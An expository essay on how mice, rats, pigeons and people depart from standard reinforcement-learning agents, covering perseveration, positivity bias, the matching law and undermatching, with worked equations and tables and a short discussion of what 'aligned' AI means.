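# How animal learning departs from standard reinforcement-learning agents, and what this means for AI design

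## What a standard agent does, and what counts as a departure from it

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a machine tries different actions, and its behaviour shifts toward the ones that brought reward. Psychologists began to study this in animals at the end of the nineteenth century. Computer scientists later turned it into a family of algorithms, taking many of the core ideas from the animal work. Neuroscientists now use these algorithms as models of animals, and find that the fit is imperfect. Mice, rats, pigeons and people do things that nobody builds a standard reinforcement-learning program to do. They go on repeating an action after a better one has become available, and they let irrelevant earlier trials influence the present one. Some keep traces of an early bias for weeks.

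In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) suggest, based on mouse data, that animals' departures from standard reinforcement learning could inform "the design of more human- or animal-aligned AI". To judge whether these departures are useful to engineers or are just defects, we need to know what a standard agent does, what an animal would have to do to depart from it, and what "aligned" means here.

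### Two ways to learn from reward

A rat in a box can press a left lever or a right lever, and each press is an *action*. The environment then gives a *reward*, which is 1 if a food pellet arrives and 0 if not. The rat's *policy* is the probability that it presses each lever in a given situation. The *value* of a lever is the reward the rat expects from pressing it, which is the rat's own estimate and can be wrong.

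In longer tasks, value has to include all expected future rewards. Cohen, Jagadish and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze with treasure at the end, where most steps bring no immediate reward. In simple choice experiments, each choice is either rewarded immediately or not at all, so value is just the expected reward of one action.

One family of programs learns values. After each press, the program changes the value of the lever it pressed:

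Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value, r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected. Each update moves the value a fraction α of the way toward the latest reward. With α at 0.5 and Q at 0, one pellet moves Q to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues continue the example, with a second pellet raising Q to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. Each step is half the size of the one before because the prediction error has halved. This is the one-step form of *Q-learning*. The full version also credits an action with the value of the best action that it makes available next.

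Values do not yet amount to choices. A common way to get from one to the other is the softmax rule:

P(left) = e^(βQ_left) / (e^(βQ_left) + e^(βQ_right))

The lever with the higher value gets the higher probability, and β sets how much higher. If left has a value of 0.75 and right has a value of 0.25, a β of 2 sends about 73% of presses to the left, and a β of 10 sends more than 99%. When β is low, the program presses the worse lever more often, which reduces its reward but gives it a chance to detect that the lever has improved.

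The other family adjusts the policy directly, and computer scientists call its members *policy-gradient* methods. The classic one is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

w ← w + α(r − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here w stands for the policy's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. The term π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The remaining term, b, is the *baseline*. The rule makes an action more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below, and the change grows with the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which teaches the rule to people who build AI agents, likens it to learning from labelled examples in which the labels are the agent's own past actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

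The baseline looks like bookkeeping. It is more than that, because it decides what a failure teaches. Suppose that the right lever always pays 1 and the left lever always pays 0, and that the program presses each of them half the time. *ABC* (2026), a paper on training with rewards that a program can verify, works through REINFORCE in just this kind of two-option task. With its formula one can compute how far a single press moves the program's preference toward the right lever (leaving out α):

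| Baseline b | After pressing right (pays 1) | After pressing left (pays 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The last column never changes because a baseline that does not depend on the action does not affect the average direction of learning. Engineers can therefore choose one for convenience. The individual steps, however, differ a great deal. With a baseline of 0, the program learns nothing from a failed press. With a baseline of 0.5, which is the average reward here, a failed press of the left lever pushes the program toward the right one. A baseline below zero would be an odd choice, though mathematically allowed, because a failed press of the left lever would make the program *more* inclined to press left again.

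Engineers choose the baseline mainly to reduce variance, the scatter of single steps around their average. A baseline that ignores the action does not always do this, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says it does. *ABC* shows that in the two-option task, using the expected reward as the baseline increases the variance once the program picks the paying option more than two thirds of the time. At 80%, the variance is nine times as high as it is without a baseline.

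Q-learning and policy gradient are solution methods for the same class of optimization problems (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Both change behaviour only through reward, and by a fixed rule. A program that does this is a *standard agent*. Many artificial systems fall outside this definition. For example, a policy that reads a record of its own earlier steps can come to depend on them in almost any way.

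### How the past gets into the present

Animals and standard agents both depend on their history, as every learner must. The value of 0.875 above, for example, is the sum of contributions from three past pellets: 0.5 from the latest, 0.25 from the one before it, and 0.125 from the first.

A standard agent can keep choosing an action after it stops being rewarded. Suppose a program with a learning rate of 0.1 values the left lever at 1 and the right lever at 0.5, and the left lever then stops giving rewards. Each unrewarded press reduces the left lever's value by a tenth, so it takes seven presses to bring that value below 0.5. The program persists because it averages its rewards slowly, though an observer might mistake this for a bad habit.

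A *history effect* is any influence of earlier trials on the present choice or on the size of the present learning step. It counts as a departure here only if it does not act through reward values. For example, a rat might favour the left lever more than its record of pellets warrants, simply because it has pressed left a lot. Or it might learn more than usual from a pellet because the previous few presses also produced pellets.

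Such influences are hard to distinguish from ordinary value learning. An animal that finds food on the left also goes left often, so its past actions and rewards are correlated. A researcher who assumes the wrong learning rate can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

### Three yardsticks

An animal is *suboptimal* if it earned less reward than something else would have earned in the same task, so the word means little unless the writer specifies the comparison. Writers on animal learning use at least three standards of comparison, one of which doesn't concern how much reward the animal earns, and they often fail to distinguish them.

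The most demanding comparison is with the *ideal observer*, a computed strategy that knows the structure of the task and makes the best use of everything seen so far. Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, trained mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction was rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and the two swapped after long blocks of trials. The mice were rewarded on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for the ideal observer and 50% for choosing at random. However, the ideal observer starts out knowing how the task works, while a mouse has to learn what it can from its rewards, which are drops of liquid.

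A *standard learning algorithm* is a less demanding comparison because, like the animal, it starts without knowing the task. One can ask separately whether the animal earns as much reward as the algorithm and whether it follows the same rule. Both answers depend on the algorithm's settings.

The *memoryless update*, also called Markovian, concerns the form of learning rather than its results. Liu and colleagues apply the term to rules in which each learning step depends only on the current trial's input, action and reward, together with the learner's present weights. They note that the weights still carry history, since they add up all the past steps. In reinforcement learning, "Markovian" more often describes an environment in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. An animal could learn by a history-dependent rule even in such an environment.

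A toy example shows how much the standards differ. One of two levers always delivers a pellet, and the other never does. Three rats each press the left lever first and get nothing. An ideal observer who knew the setup would then press the right lever, certain of getting a pellet.

Rat A is a Q-learner that began with a value of 0 for both levers. The failed press on the left lever leaves both values at 0, so A is equally likely to press either lever next. It does worse than the ideal observer, but it follows a standard algorithm exactly, and its update is memoryless.

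Rat B learns values exactly as A does, but it also has an *action kernel*, a running average of past actions that gives recent ones the most weight. The kernel adds to B's preference for its recent actions. Suppose one press of the left lever adds 0.6 to the logarithm of the odds of pressing left. B then has about a 65% chance of returning to the empty lever, so it does worse than both the ideal observer and A. But its update is still memoryless if the kernel counts among its present settings, because the new kernel depends only on the old kernel and the latest action. The model that Lebedeva and colleagues fitted to their mice has a perseverative part of the same form.

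Rat C goes to the right lever and stays there permanently, as the ideal observer would. But each pellet strengthens C's preference for that lever twice as much if the previous press also produced a pellet. C's learning rule is therefore not memoryless, even though counting its pellets would reveal nothing wrong.

The first of two complications is that C's update would be memoryless if a trace of the last reward counted as one of C's settings, as the kernel did for B. Any finding that an animal's learning depends on history is therefore relative to what the researcher counted as a setting.

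The other concerns A's starting values. If A had started with a value of 0.5 for each lever, the failed press would have lowered the left lever's value to 0.25, leaving the right lever's value higher. With β at 4, A would then have pressed right 73% of the time, a noticeably better result from the same learning rule. Anyone who claims that an animal does worse than "Q-learning" therefore needs to state the starting values, the learning rate and β.

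### Thorndike's two laws

The difference between A and B is much older than computers. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike timed how long cats took to escape from puzzle boxes, which they could open by pulling a string or pressing a platform. The times fell with practice, in some cases from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike stated two laws of learning. Under the *law of effect*, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so tends to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. Under the *law of exercise*, a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation in proportion to how often, how vigorously and for how long the animal has made it there.

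Thorndike saw that the laws could conflict. An indifferent act an animal performs often might end up with a closer connection than a satisfying act it performs rarely.

Standard agents implement only the law of effect. In the value update, the action only determines which value changes. If the reward matches the expectation, that value stays the same, however many times the agent presses. REINFORCE likewise makes no update when the reward equals the baseline. The exception, shown in the last row of the table above, is a baseline below zero. Every press then makes another press more likely, whether or not it was rewarded, although rewarded presses have a stronger effect. Trial by trial, such an agent would appear to obey both laws.

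Researchers who want to model real choices often add the second law back explicitly. Cohen and colleagues describe a study of people aged 8 to 30 who chose between two boxes, one of which gave rewards at any given time. The model was a variant of Q-learning with an extra perseverance parameter, which makes the last choice more likely to be repeated.

Thorndike eventually stopped believing in the law of exercise. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, describes the best-known experiment, in which blindfolded volunteers tried many hundreds of times to draw a four-inch line without feedback. If repetition alone strengthened a response, the lengths each person drew most often at the start should have become more common and displaced the others, but they did not. When Thorndike told people how long each line was, they improved. "I was wrong," he wrote, and concluded that repetition matters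 chiefly because an act has to occur before reward can affect it.

Thorndike also withdrew the half of the law of effect that dealt with punishment, because he had found punishment far weaker than reward. Hearst doubts that the comparison was fair. In one set of experiments, chicks that chose correctly got a minute of food and company, while chicks that chose wrongly got a mild punishment of thirty seconds alone in a small space.

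The line-drawing result is weak grounds for rejecting the law of exercise, because drawing a line blind is a noisy movement, quite different from choosing between two levers. People do keep to the same morning routine, but *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* counts this as only indirect evidence for the law. The routine may persist because it works. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* provides more direct support. Its computational modelling of people's responses indicated that habits grow through repetition alone, and grow stronger with the number of repetitions. The usual computational model of habit cannot account for this, because it treats habit as a product of reward.

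The law of exercise predicts what is now called *perseveration*, which means repeating an action because one took it before, beyond what its rewards justify. Usage is not settled. *Multi-plasticities*, a chapter on the subject, links perseveration to the law of exercise and habit to the law of effect, so what some researchers call a habit others would call perseveration. The chapter also requires the repetition to run against the individual's present goal. This condition works well for a patient who has to sort cards by a new rule but keeps using the old one, and less well for a mouse, because the experimenter has to assume what the mouse's goal is.

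### Two meanings of "aligned"

The phrase "human- or animal-aligned AI" is ambiguous. It can mean *behavioural alignment*, where an AI system learns or acts similarly to humans or animals, or *value alignment*, where it acts to promote what humans or animals want or what is good for them.

Liu and colleagues use the phrase to mean likeness. It appears in their discussion of "biologically-aligned learning systems", and they go on to propose digital twins, AI models that mimic how a particular individual learns. The other meaning is the usual one in writing on AI safety. Rawat, for example, treats alignment as learning rewards from human preferences and deciding whose preferences to count.

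A machine can copy an animal's behaviour without serving the animal, and vice versa. A faithful copy of Rat B, including the kernel, would be very well aligned with B in the behavioural sense, but it would return to the empty lever just as often. A machine that served B would open the lever with the food behind it, and it need not resemble a rat. Likeness could still help indirectly, because the machine has to work out what B wants. If its only evidence is B's presses, it should account for the kernel, or it may wrongly infer that B prefers the empty lever.

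## Reward-choice experiments: repeating an action after the reward has moved

An animal that chooses a side only because it is rewarded there should switch soon after the rewards stop. Experimenters test this with *reversal tasks*, in which the better of two options becomes the worse one without warning. Lebedeva and colleagues' mice did a task of this kind and earned a reward on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for the ideal observer.

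Ten mice each rested their front paws on a rubber wheel while a metal plate held their heads still. In each trial, the mouse held the wheel motionless for a fifth of a second, heard a tone, and turned the wheel left or right. It then got either a drop of sugar water or a burst of white noise. The tone did not indicate the better side, which stayed the same for 125 to 175 trials and then switched. The mice had already trained on an easier version, in which one side was always rewarded and the other never was, and they typically took 4 to 12 weeks to become proficient at the final version.

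After a swap, the mice took 11.3 trials on average to get back to choosing the better side half the time. The ideal observer took 2.2. It can switch this quickly because an unrewarded turn is four times as likely on the worse side as on the better one (80% against 20%), and two in a row are sixteen times as likely.

The mice were slow to switch sides after a swap, but those eleven trials account for only a small part of their lost rewards. Most of the loss came from never fully committing to the better side. A hundred trials into a block, long after the last swap, they still chose it only 75% of the time, compared with 97% for the ideal observer. At those rates, a mouse earns a reward on 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of trials, and the observer earns one on about 78%. So 13 of the 15 percentage points between them were there even late in the block.

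### Separating past choices from past rewards

Slow switching does not prove that the mice perseverated, because an animal that averages its rewards over many trials will also switch slowly. Lebedeva and colleagues therefore tried to predict each choice from the previous five trials. They used one set of weights for the side chosen and another for the combination of side and outcome, in which a rewarded right turn and an unrewarded left turn both count as evidence for the right. The weights on past choices were larger than the weights on the combination at all five steps back in the mice, but not in the ideal observer.

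The researchers then fitted thirteen models to the mice's behavior and scored them on held-out trials. The five best models all included some form of perseveration, and their scores did not differ significantly. In simulations, each of the other eight, including standard Q-learning, behaved in some way that the real mice did not.

This is good evidence that something makes the mice repeat their choices, but it doesn't show how they learn from reward. Three of the five best models add perseveration to an ideal observer. Another is a form of Q-learning in which the value of the unchosen side decays towards zero, while an unrewarded choice can move the value of the chosen side towards a nonzero number. If that number is positive, choosing a side can make it more attractive than the other side even without a reward, so a rule that looks like value learning can also produce perseveration.

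For closer study, Lebedeva and colleagues picked the simplest of the five:

log odds of turning right = P + R + b

P ← P + α_P(λ_P C − P)

R ← R + α_R(λ_R C F − R)

C is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, and F is +1 for a reward and −1 for none. P is an action kernel, an average of past choices that ignores their outcomes. R averages choice times outcome, so it moves towards the right after a rewarded right turn or an unrewarded left one. P and R each have their own learning rate, α, and their own limit, λ, on how far they can get from zero. The last term, b, is a fixed preference for one side. P represents Thorndike's law of exercise and R his law of effect.

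Suppose the learning rates are 0.1 for P and 0.15 for R, the ceilings are 2 and 0.6, and there is no bias. These are round numbers in roughly the proportions the researchers found in their mice.

| What the agent has done | P | R | Chance of turning right next | Chance on R alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewarded right turns | 1.30 | 0.48 | 86% | 62% |
| Then five unrewarded right turns | 1.59 | −0.12 | 81% | 47% |
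| Then four rewarded left turns | 0.35 | −0.35 | 50% | 41% |

By the fifth failure, R has changed sign and slightly favours the left, but P has increased because the agent kept turning right. The agent therefore still turns right about 81% of the time, compared with 47% if it used R alone.

More failures would not stop the agent favouring right turns. If it kept turning right without reward, P would climb towards 2 and R would sink towards −0.6. The log odds would settle at 1.4, which is still an 80% chance of turning right. The agent can recover only because about one turn in five goes left by chance, and each left turn lowers P. Leaving aside any fixed bias, the fitted model of every mouse in the study can get stuck in the same way, because the ceiling on P was above the ceiling on R in all ten, and on average 3.67 times as high. P also retained the effect of past trials for longer, since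 R's learning rate was about 1.33 times P's.

### Why repetition can help a weak learner

Lebedeva and colleagues ran simulations that suggest some perseveration is useful, although the results above make it look like a defect. They kept each mouse's fitted settings, varied only the ceiling on P, and counted the rewards. Very strong perseveration reduced reward, as one would expect, but so did very weak perseveration. The best amount was close to what the mice actually had.

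The agent in the table shows how this can happen. While the right side is the better one, R averages only 0.36, because one outcome in five is misleading. With R alone, the agent would choose the right side about 59% of the time. But P averages past choices, which already lean to the right, so it pushes the next choices further that way. The agent ends up choosing the right side roughly 85% of the time. Perseveration here amplifies a weak signal. After each swap it favors the wrong side for a while, but swaps are about 150 trials apart, so the benefit outweighs the harm.

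Strengthening the signal itself is a better way to get the same benefit. If the ceiling on R were 6 instead of 0.6, R would average 3.6, and a simulated mouse whose R stayed near that average would choose the better side about 97% of the time. The learning rate for R must also be lower, because a higher ceiling magnifies everything, including the effect of each chance failure. When Lebedeva and colleagues changed both settings in these directions, the simulated mice earned more reward than the real ones, and perseveration gave them no further advantage.

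The mice performed worse than the ideal observer, and worse than the model of their own behavior did with better settings. But they did better than a mouse would if it learned just as weakly from reward and did not perseverate. Silencing part of the frontal cortex made mice repeat choices less and choose the better side less often. This fits the idea that perseveration helped them, although the silencing also weakened the influence of past rewards.

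It is harder to explain why the mice learned so weakly from reward. The number of training sessions a mouse had needed did not correlate with how strongly it perseverated, though ten mice is a small sample for detecting such a link. Repetition may also have helped the mice respond faster. Their responses were faster when P strongly favored one side, although the correlation was weak (−0.15), and the strength of R made no difference.

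The value of 3.67 does not apply to mice in general. Perseveration was weaker in several other reversal tasks with head-fixed animals. Lebedeva and colleagues suggest that their long blocks may have encouraged it, or that reversing a wheel takes a mouse more effort than licking on the other side. Rats in a maze version of the task tended to alternate. Some experimenters also "bait" the options, so that a reward, once set, remains until the animal collects it. The longer an animal neglects one side, the more likely that side is to hold a reward, and mice in one such task tended to avoid the side they had just chosen.

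### Three timescales in rats

Rats, too, have a process that follows reward and a slower one that repeats past choices. Researchers at Princeton University had twenty rats make more than a million choices between two ports, where they poked their noses to get water. The chance of reward at each port drifted from trial to trial. The researchers began with very flexible models, in which almost any recent history could affect the next choice, rather than with a theory of how rats learn. They looked for regularities in the fitted weights, built those into a simpler model, checked that it predicted the rats' choices about as well, and repeated these steps. The final model had three components and seven parameters fitted to each rat.

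One component was reward-seeking and depended on only the last few trials. Another perseverated and had a somewhat longer memory. The third changed very slowly and favoured the port where the rat had *failed* more often. A failure on the left moved it towards the left, and a reward at either port moved it back towards zero. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is due after a run of losses. The researchers had not expected it, had no ready explanation, and said it might be specific to their set-up. Standard agents do nothing like this. Even a policy gradient with a baseline below zero strengthens rewarded actions more than failed ones.

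Removing any of the three components made the model's predictions worse, and adding more components of the same kinds did not improve them. The three-component model also predicted the choices of all twenty rats better than both standard Q-learning and an ideal observer did.

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, found a similar split in a more complicated task. Rats first chose a port, which led 80% of the time to one of two further ports and otherwise to the other. Only the further ports could give water, and the better one changed at unpredictable times. The rats planned, choosing the first port according to where it was likely to lead. They also perseverated strongly, and the perseverative part again learned more slowly than the part guided by reward. The agreement between this study and the mouse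 study is less independent than it looks, because Kevin Miller worked on both and their models belong to the same family.

### The rival account: good news counts for more

An animal can also repeat itself too much without any law of exercise. Suppose that it learns more from outcomes that are better than expected than from outcomes that are worse. This is *positivity bias*, and it needs only one change to the value update, which Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, write in this form:

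Q ← Q + α₊(r − Q) if r is above Q

Q ← Q + α₋(r − Q) if r is below Q

The bias exists when α₊ is larger than α₋. Suppose two levers each deliver a pellet half the time, and both start with a value of 0.5. A rat presses left twice, getting a pellet and then nothing. If both learning rates are 0.25, the left lever's value goes to 0.63 and then to 0.47, and the rat now slightly prefers the right lever. If α₊ is 0.4 and α₋ is 0.1, the value goes to 0.70 and then to 0.63, so the rat still prefers the left. If it keeps pressing left, that lever's value will drift up towards 0.8 while the unpressed right lever stays at 0.5, and to an observer the rat will seem stuck in a habit.

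When people also see what the other option would have given them, the bias broadens into *confirmation bias*. They then learn more from any outcome that supports their choice, including poor results from the option they rejected.

A program with two learning rates is still a standard agent, though one with unusual settings, so if positivity bias explained all the excess repetition, there would be no need to bring back Thorndike's second law. Which account is right also matters for describing people. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* concerns volunteers who kept choosing an on-screen character that rarely responded well to them. They may have given great weight to each rare smile, or they may simply have got used to choosing that character. The paper favours the second explanation.

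### How one bias passes for the other

A researcher who fits a model with two learning rates and no action kernel can find a positivity bias in an animal that learns equally from good and bad outcomes. This will happen if the animal has an action kernel that makes it repeat its choices. When it goes left, gets nothing, and goes left again, the model can reproduce the repeat only if failures count for little, so α₋ comes out low. The animal also repeats rewarded choices more often than their rewards justify, which pushes α₊ up.

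Kentaro Katahira pointed out this danger in 2018. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed it with simulated agents whose two learning rates were both 0.5. They also found the opposite error, in which agents with rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and no kernel seemed to perseverate when the fitted model had a kernel and only one learning rate.

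The obvious remedy is a hybrid model that includes both mechanisms and estimates from the data how much of the repetition each explains. Sugawara and Katahira had 143 people choose between pairs of symbols for points online. A model with two learning rates and no kernel showed a clear positivity bias, while the hybrid showed none. The bias disappeared only when the kernel covered several past choices. A kernel covering only the latest choice left some of the bias in place, and Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had considered only that kind in an influential 2017 study. Sugawara and Katahira refitted the data from that study, which had 20 participants in each of its two experiments. The bias disappeared where people had seen only the outcome of their own choice, but a little remained where they had seen both outcomes. In a third dataset, from Niv and colleagues, an asymmetry remained under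 the hybrid model, but with more learning from bad outcomes than from good ones.

*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), a larger reanalysis covering nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials, found more support for the bias towards confirming outcomes. Adding a gradual kernel significantly shrank the bias, but it remained when the experiments were taken together, and it differed significantly from zero in most of them individually. Hoxha and colleagues treated this as settling that both mechanisms are present, and simulated which of the two evolution would favour (mostly positivity bias).

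The matter was not quite settled, because the hybrid model is itself biased. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found that fitting it can show a learning asymmetry in agents that have none. They took ten published experiments and fitted every participant's choices with a model that allowed perseveration but forced the two learning rates to be equal. They used each person's fitted settings to simulate 1,001 new sets of choices, then fitted the hybrid model to those. Any asymmetry in the results had to be false, yet one appeared in nearly all ten experiments.

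Part of the problem is that researchers often fit the model with a built-in assumption that the weight on the kernel is probably near zero, which prevents wild estimates from short datasets. When people do perseverate, this assumption makes the estimated weight too low, and the leftover repetition shows up as a difference between the learning rates. Dropping the assumption reduced the error but didn't remove it. In a simulated version of one common design, the false bias lasted until each participant had done about 7,000 trials, while a typical experiment of this kind has 200 to 400.

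Vidal-Perez and colleagues then used the simulations to estimate how large a false bias perseveration alone would produce in each experiment, and tested whether the measured bias was larger. When they measured the bias as the plain difference between the two learning rates, it was significant in six of the ten experiments under the older method and in five under the new test. When they measured the difference relative to the overall rate of learning, the number of experiments with a significant bias fell from eight to four. Only three experiments passed the new test on both measures, but the bias remained highly significant across all ten together.

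Evidence about forced choices may not save the positivity account. The forum post *linkpost choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reproduces the abstract of experiments in which people showed the asymmetry after choices they had made freely but not after choices someone else had made for them. People may be protecting their own decisions, but if a kernel records only a person's own choices, perseveration should also produce a false asymmetry after free choices and not after forced ones. Of the three experiments in the reanalysis that mixed free and forced choices, none passed the new test on both measures.

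People probably do have some positivity bias, but it is smaller and less widespread than the early studies suggested. Estimates for individuals are much less reliable. As an example, Vidal-Perez and colleagues cite a report that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn unusually little from bad outcomes. If these patients perseverate more than others, the same fitted numbers could appear even if they learn normally from bad outcomes.

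### Experiments that could tell them apart

One could look for a choice on which the two accounts make different predictions, instead of arguing over fitted models. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated the candidate models, including one of their own.

| Situation | With positivity or confirmation bias | With perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Two options that pay equally well | Settles on one of them | Settles on one of them |
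| The better option becomes the worse one | Slow to leave | Slow to leave |
| A sure 0 points, or an even chance of +1 or −1 | Takes the gamble, if the bias is strong | Takes the sure thing |
| Options with equal averages, met separately during learning | Prefers the more variable of two good options and the less variable of two bad ones | No preference |

The first two rows don't distinguish between the accounts, although researchers have proposed both as signs of confirmation bias. The second row describes what the mice did after a swap. The gamble can distinguish between the accounts in principle, but in the simulations people would take it only if their bias were stronger than usual, and a person with both tendencies might well choose the sure thing.

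Katahira's 2018 test instead uses cases in which someone has chosen the same option twice running, and measures how the two outcomes combine to affect the third choice. If α₊ is 0.5 and α₋ is 0.2, a reward on the second trial erases half of what the first trial taught, while a failure erases only a fifth. The first outcome should therefore affect the third choice less when the second outcome is a reward than when it is a failure. Sugawara and Katahira looked for this pattern in their 143 people and found no sign of it. According to Vidal-Perez and colleagues, perseveration can produce the same pattern in tasks without reversals, and a tendency to alternate can produce it even in tasks with reversals. Since the test's errors are mainly false positives, the negative result is still some evidence against a bias.

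Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose the design in the last row of the table. Two good options give 2 points on average and two bad ones give 1, and within each pair one option varies more than the other. During learning, the participant always chooses between a good option and a bad one, and sees how many points each would have given. Later, the participant chooses between the two good options and between the two bad ones, without feedback. A person with confirmation bias has overweighted the best results of the options they chose and the worst results of those they rejected, so the variable option should look better in the good pair and worse in the bad pair. Perseveration would not favour either option in a pair, because the person has chosen both about equally often. A simple preference for risk would favour the variable option in both pairs. The proposal is supported by simulations, but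 its value with real participants is unproven. A version for mice would also need some way to show a mouse the reward it would have received from the other option.

The evidence in animals still comes from fitted models, and it is mixed. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that the asymmetry generally appears across contexts and species. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* cites work in which rodents learned about ten times as fast from a reward as from its absence when rewards were scarce. In its own experiment, 13 mice pressed a lever for rewards that required more and more presses, and a model with two learning rates did no better than plain Q-learning.

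In tasks where reward moves between two options, the evidence for perseveration is stronger than the evidence for positivity bias. Q-learning with positivity bias was one of the eight models that failed to match the behavior of the mice studied by Lebedeva and colleagues, and it fit every one of the Princeton rats worse than the three-part model did. Those rats averaged about 54,000 trials each, far more than the 7,000 at which the false bias faded in simulations of a human task. But neither research group reported a model that combined two learning rates with a separate action kernel, so these animals may have had a positivity bias as well.

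## Experiments in which animals settle for less food

The wheel-turning mice missed out on reward mostly because they kept choosing the worse side. Since about 1960, psychologists have studied how animals divide their choices between better and worse options, and one rule describes the division fairly well in many species. They have also found tasks in which birds reliably prefer the option that gives them less food.

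### The matching law

In 1961 Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*, described how three hungry pigeons divided their pecks between two keys. Each key had its own timer, which made grain available at irregular intervals. Once available, the grain waited until the pigeon pecked that key. Herrnstein varied how often each key paid while keeping the total at about one feeding every minute and a half. The birds' pecks followed what is now the *matching law*:

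B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the bird got from them. A key that supplied 70% of the food got about 70% of the pecks. The largest departure from the law was about 8%.

The matching law is easy to misapply because it concerns the rewards an animal receives, which depend on its choices. Suppose a rat's left lever gives a pellet on 40% of presses and its right lever on 20%, whatever the rat has done before. Pressing only the left lever yields 40 pellets per 100 presses. A rat that divides its presses two to one, in proportion to the odds, gets ⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 20 = 33.3 pellets, a sixth fewer. This rat does not follow the matching law, because it gets 80% of its pellets from the left lever (26.7 out of 33.3) but makes only 67% of its presses there. If it raised the left lever's share of presses to 80%,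 that lever's share of pellets would rise to 89%. The two shares become equal only when the rat presses a single lever, and if that is the left one, the rat also gets as many pellets as it can.

Timers like Herrnstein's change the problem because they bait the options, as some of the reversal tasks for mice did. Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, analysed an experiment of this kind, in which mice licked one of two tubes for water. In one version, a drop became available with a 40% chance per trial on the better side and a 10% chance on the worse side. After four trials of neglect, the worse side has a drop on the fifth with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which is slightly better than another routine visit to the better side. The better side also refills while the mouse is away. One can work out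 what a mouse would earn by following a regular pattern:

| Visits to the better side for each visit to the worse | Share of choices to the better side | Share of rewards from the better side | Drops per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 77% | 41.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 79% | 43.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 82% | 45.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 83% | 45.1 |
| 6 | 86% | 83% | 45.2 |
| Better side only | 100% | 100% | 40.0 |

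The best regular pattern is to choose the better side six times for every choice of the other. Matching occurs at a ratio of about five to one and earns almost exactly as much water. Always choosing the better side also satisfies the matching equation, but the mouse then gets more than a tenth less water. Remembering recent choices can raise reward on such schedules, since the animal can then go back to the side it has neglected.

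Herrnstein and William Vaughan later proposed *melioration* as a way an animal might arrive at matching. The animal shifts its choices toward whichever option currently yields more reward per visit, and stops when the yields are equal. Equal yields mean R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, which is the matching law rearranged. In the table, the better side yields more per visit at four to one (46% against 41%) and slightly less at five to one (45% against 47%), so a meliorating mouse would settle between those ratios. With fixed odds, the yields never become equal, and the animal ends up choosing only the better option.

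Melioration ignores how a shift affects total reward, so it can fall short of an ideal observer, which would count the trials since its last visit to each side. Here the shortfall is less than 1%. Melioration also doesn't depart from standard reinforcement learning, because a one-step Q-learner does the same thing. It estimates each side's average reward per visit, without tracking how long it has been away, and favours the side with the higher estimate.

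### Undermatching

Most experiments find that animals favour the better option less than the law predicts, which psychologists call *undermatching*. To prevent this, Herrnstein withheld food for 1.5 seconds after a pigeon switched keys during most of his experiment. Without this delay, two birds that got about 66% of their food from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein attributed this to food sometimes arriving on the first peck after a switch, which rewarded the birds for switching.

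Trepka and colleagues found undermatching in 16 mice on the water task and in four monkeys that chose between shapes by looking at them. For the monkeys, one shape gave juice 80% of the time and the other 20%, or 70% and 30%, until the odds reversed. Undermatching therefore always reduced the amount of juice the monkeys could expect. It doesn't necessarily reduce a mouse's water by much, since even a two-to-one division earns 97% of the best figure in the table. Both species earned more in the blocks where they undermatched less.

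The best single predictor of undermatching was how inconsistently an animal behaved after choosing the worse option and getting nothing. Trepka and colleagues measured this inconsistency using *entropy*, the uncertainty about what the animal will do next. An animal that always switches after such a failure has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that stays or switches with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. Their score accounted for about 50% of the variation in undermatching in mice and 41% in monkeys. However, the score also increases with the number of such failures, and an animal that chooses the worse option more often will have more of them. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how the score is calculated, so it is weaker evidence about what causes undermatching than the percentages suggest.

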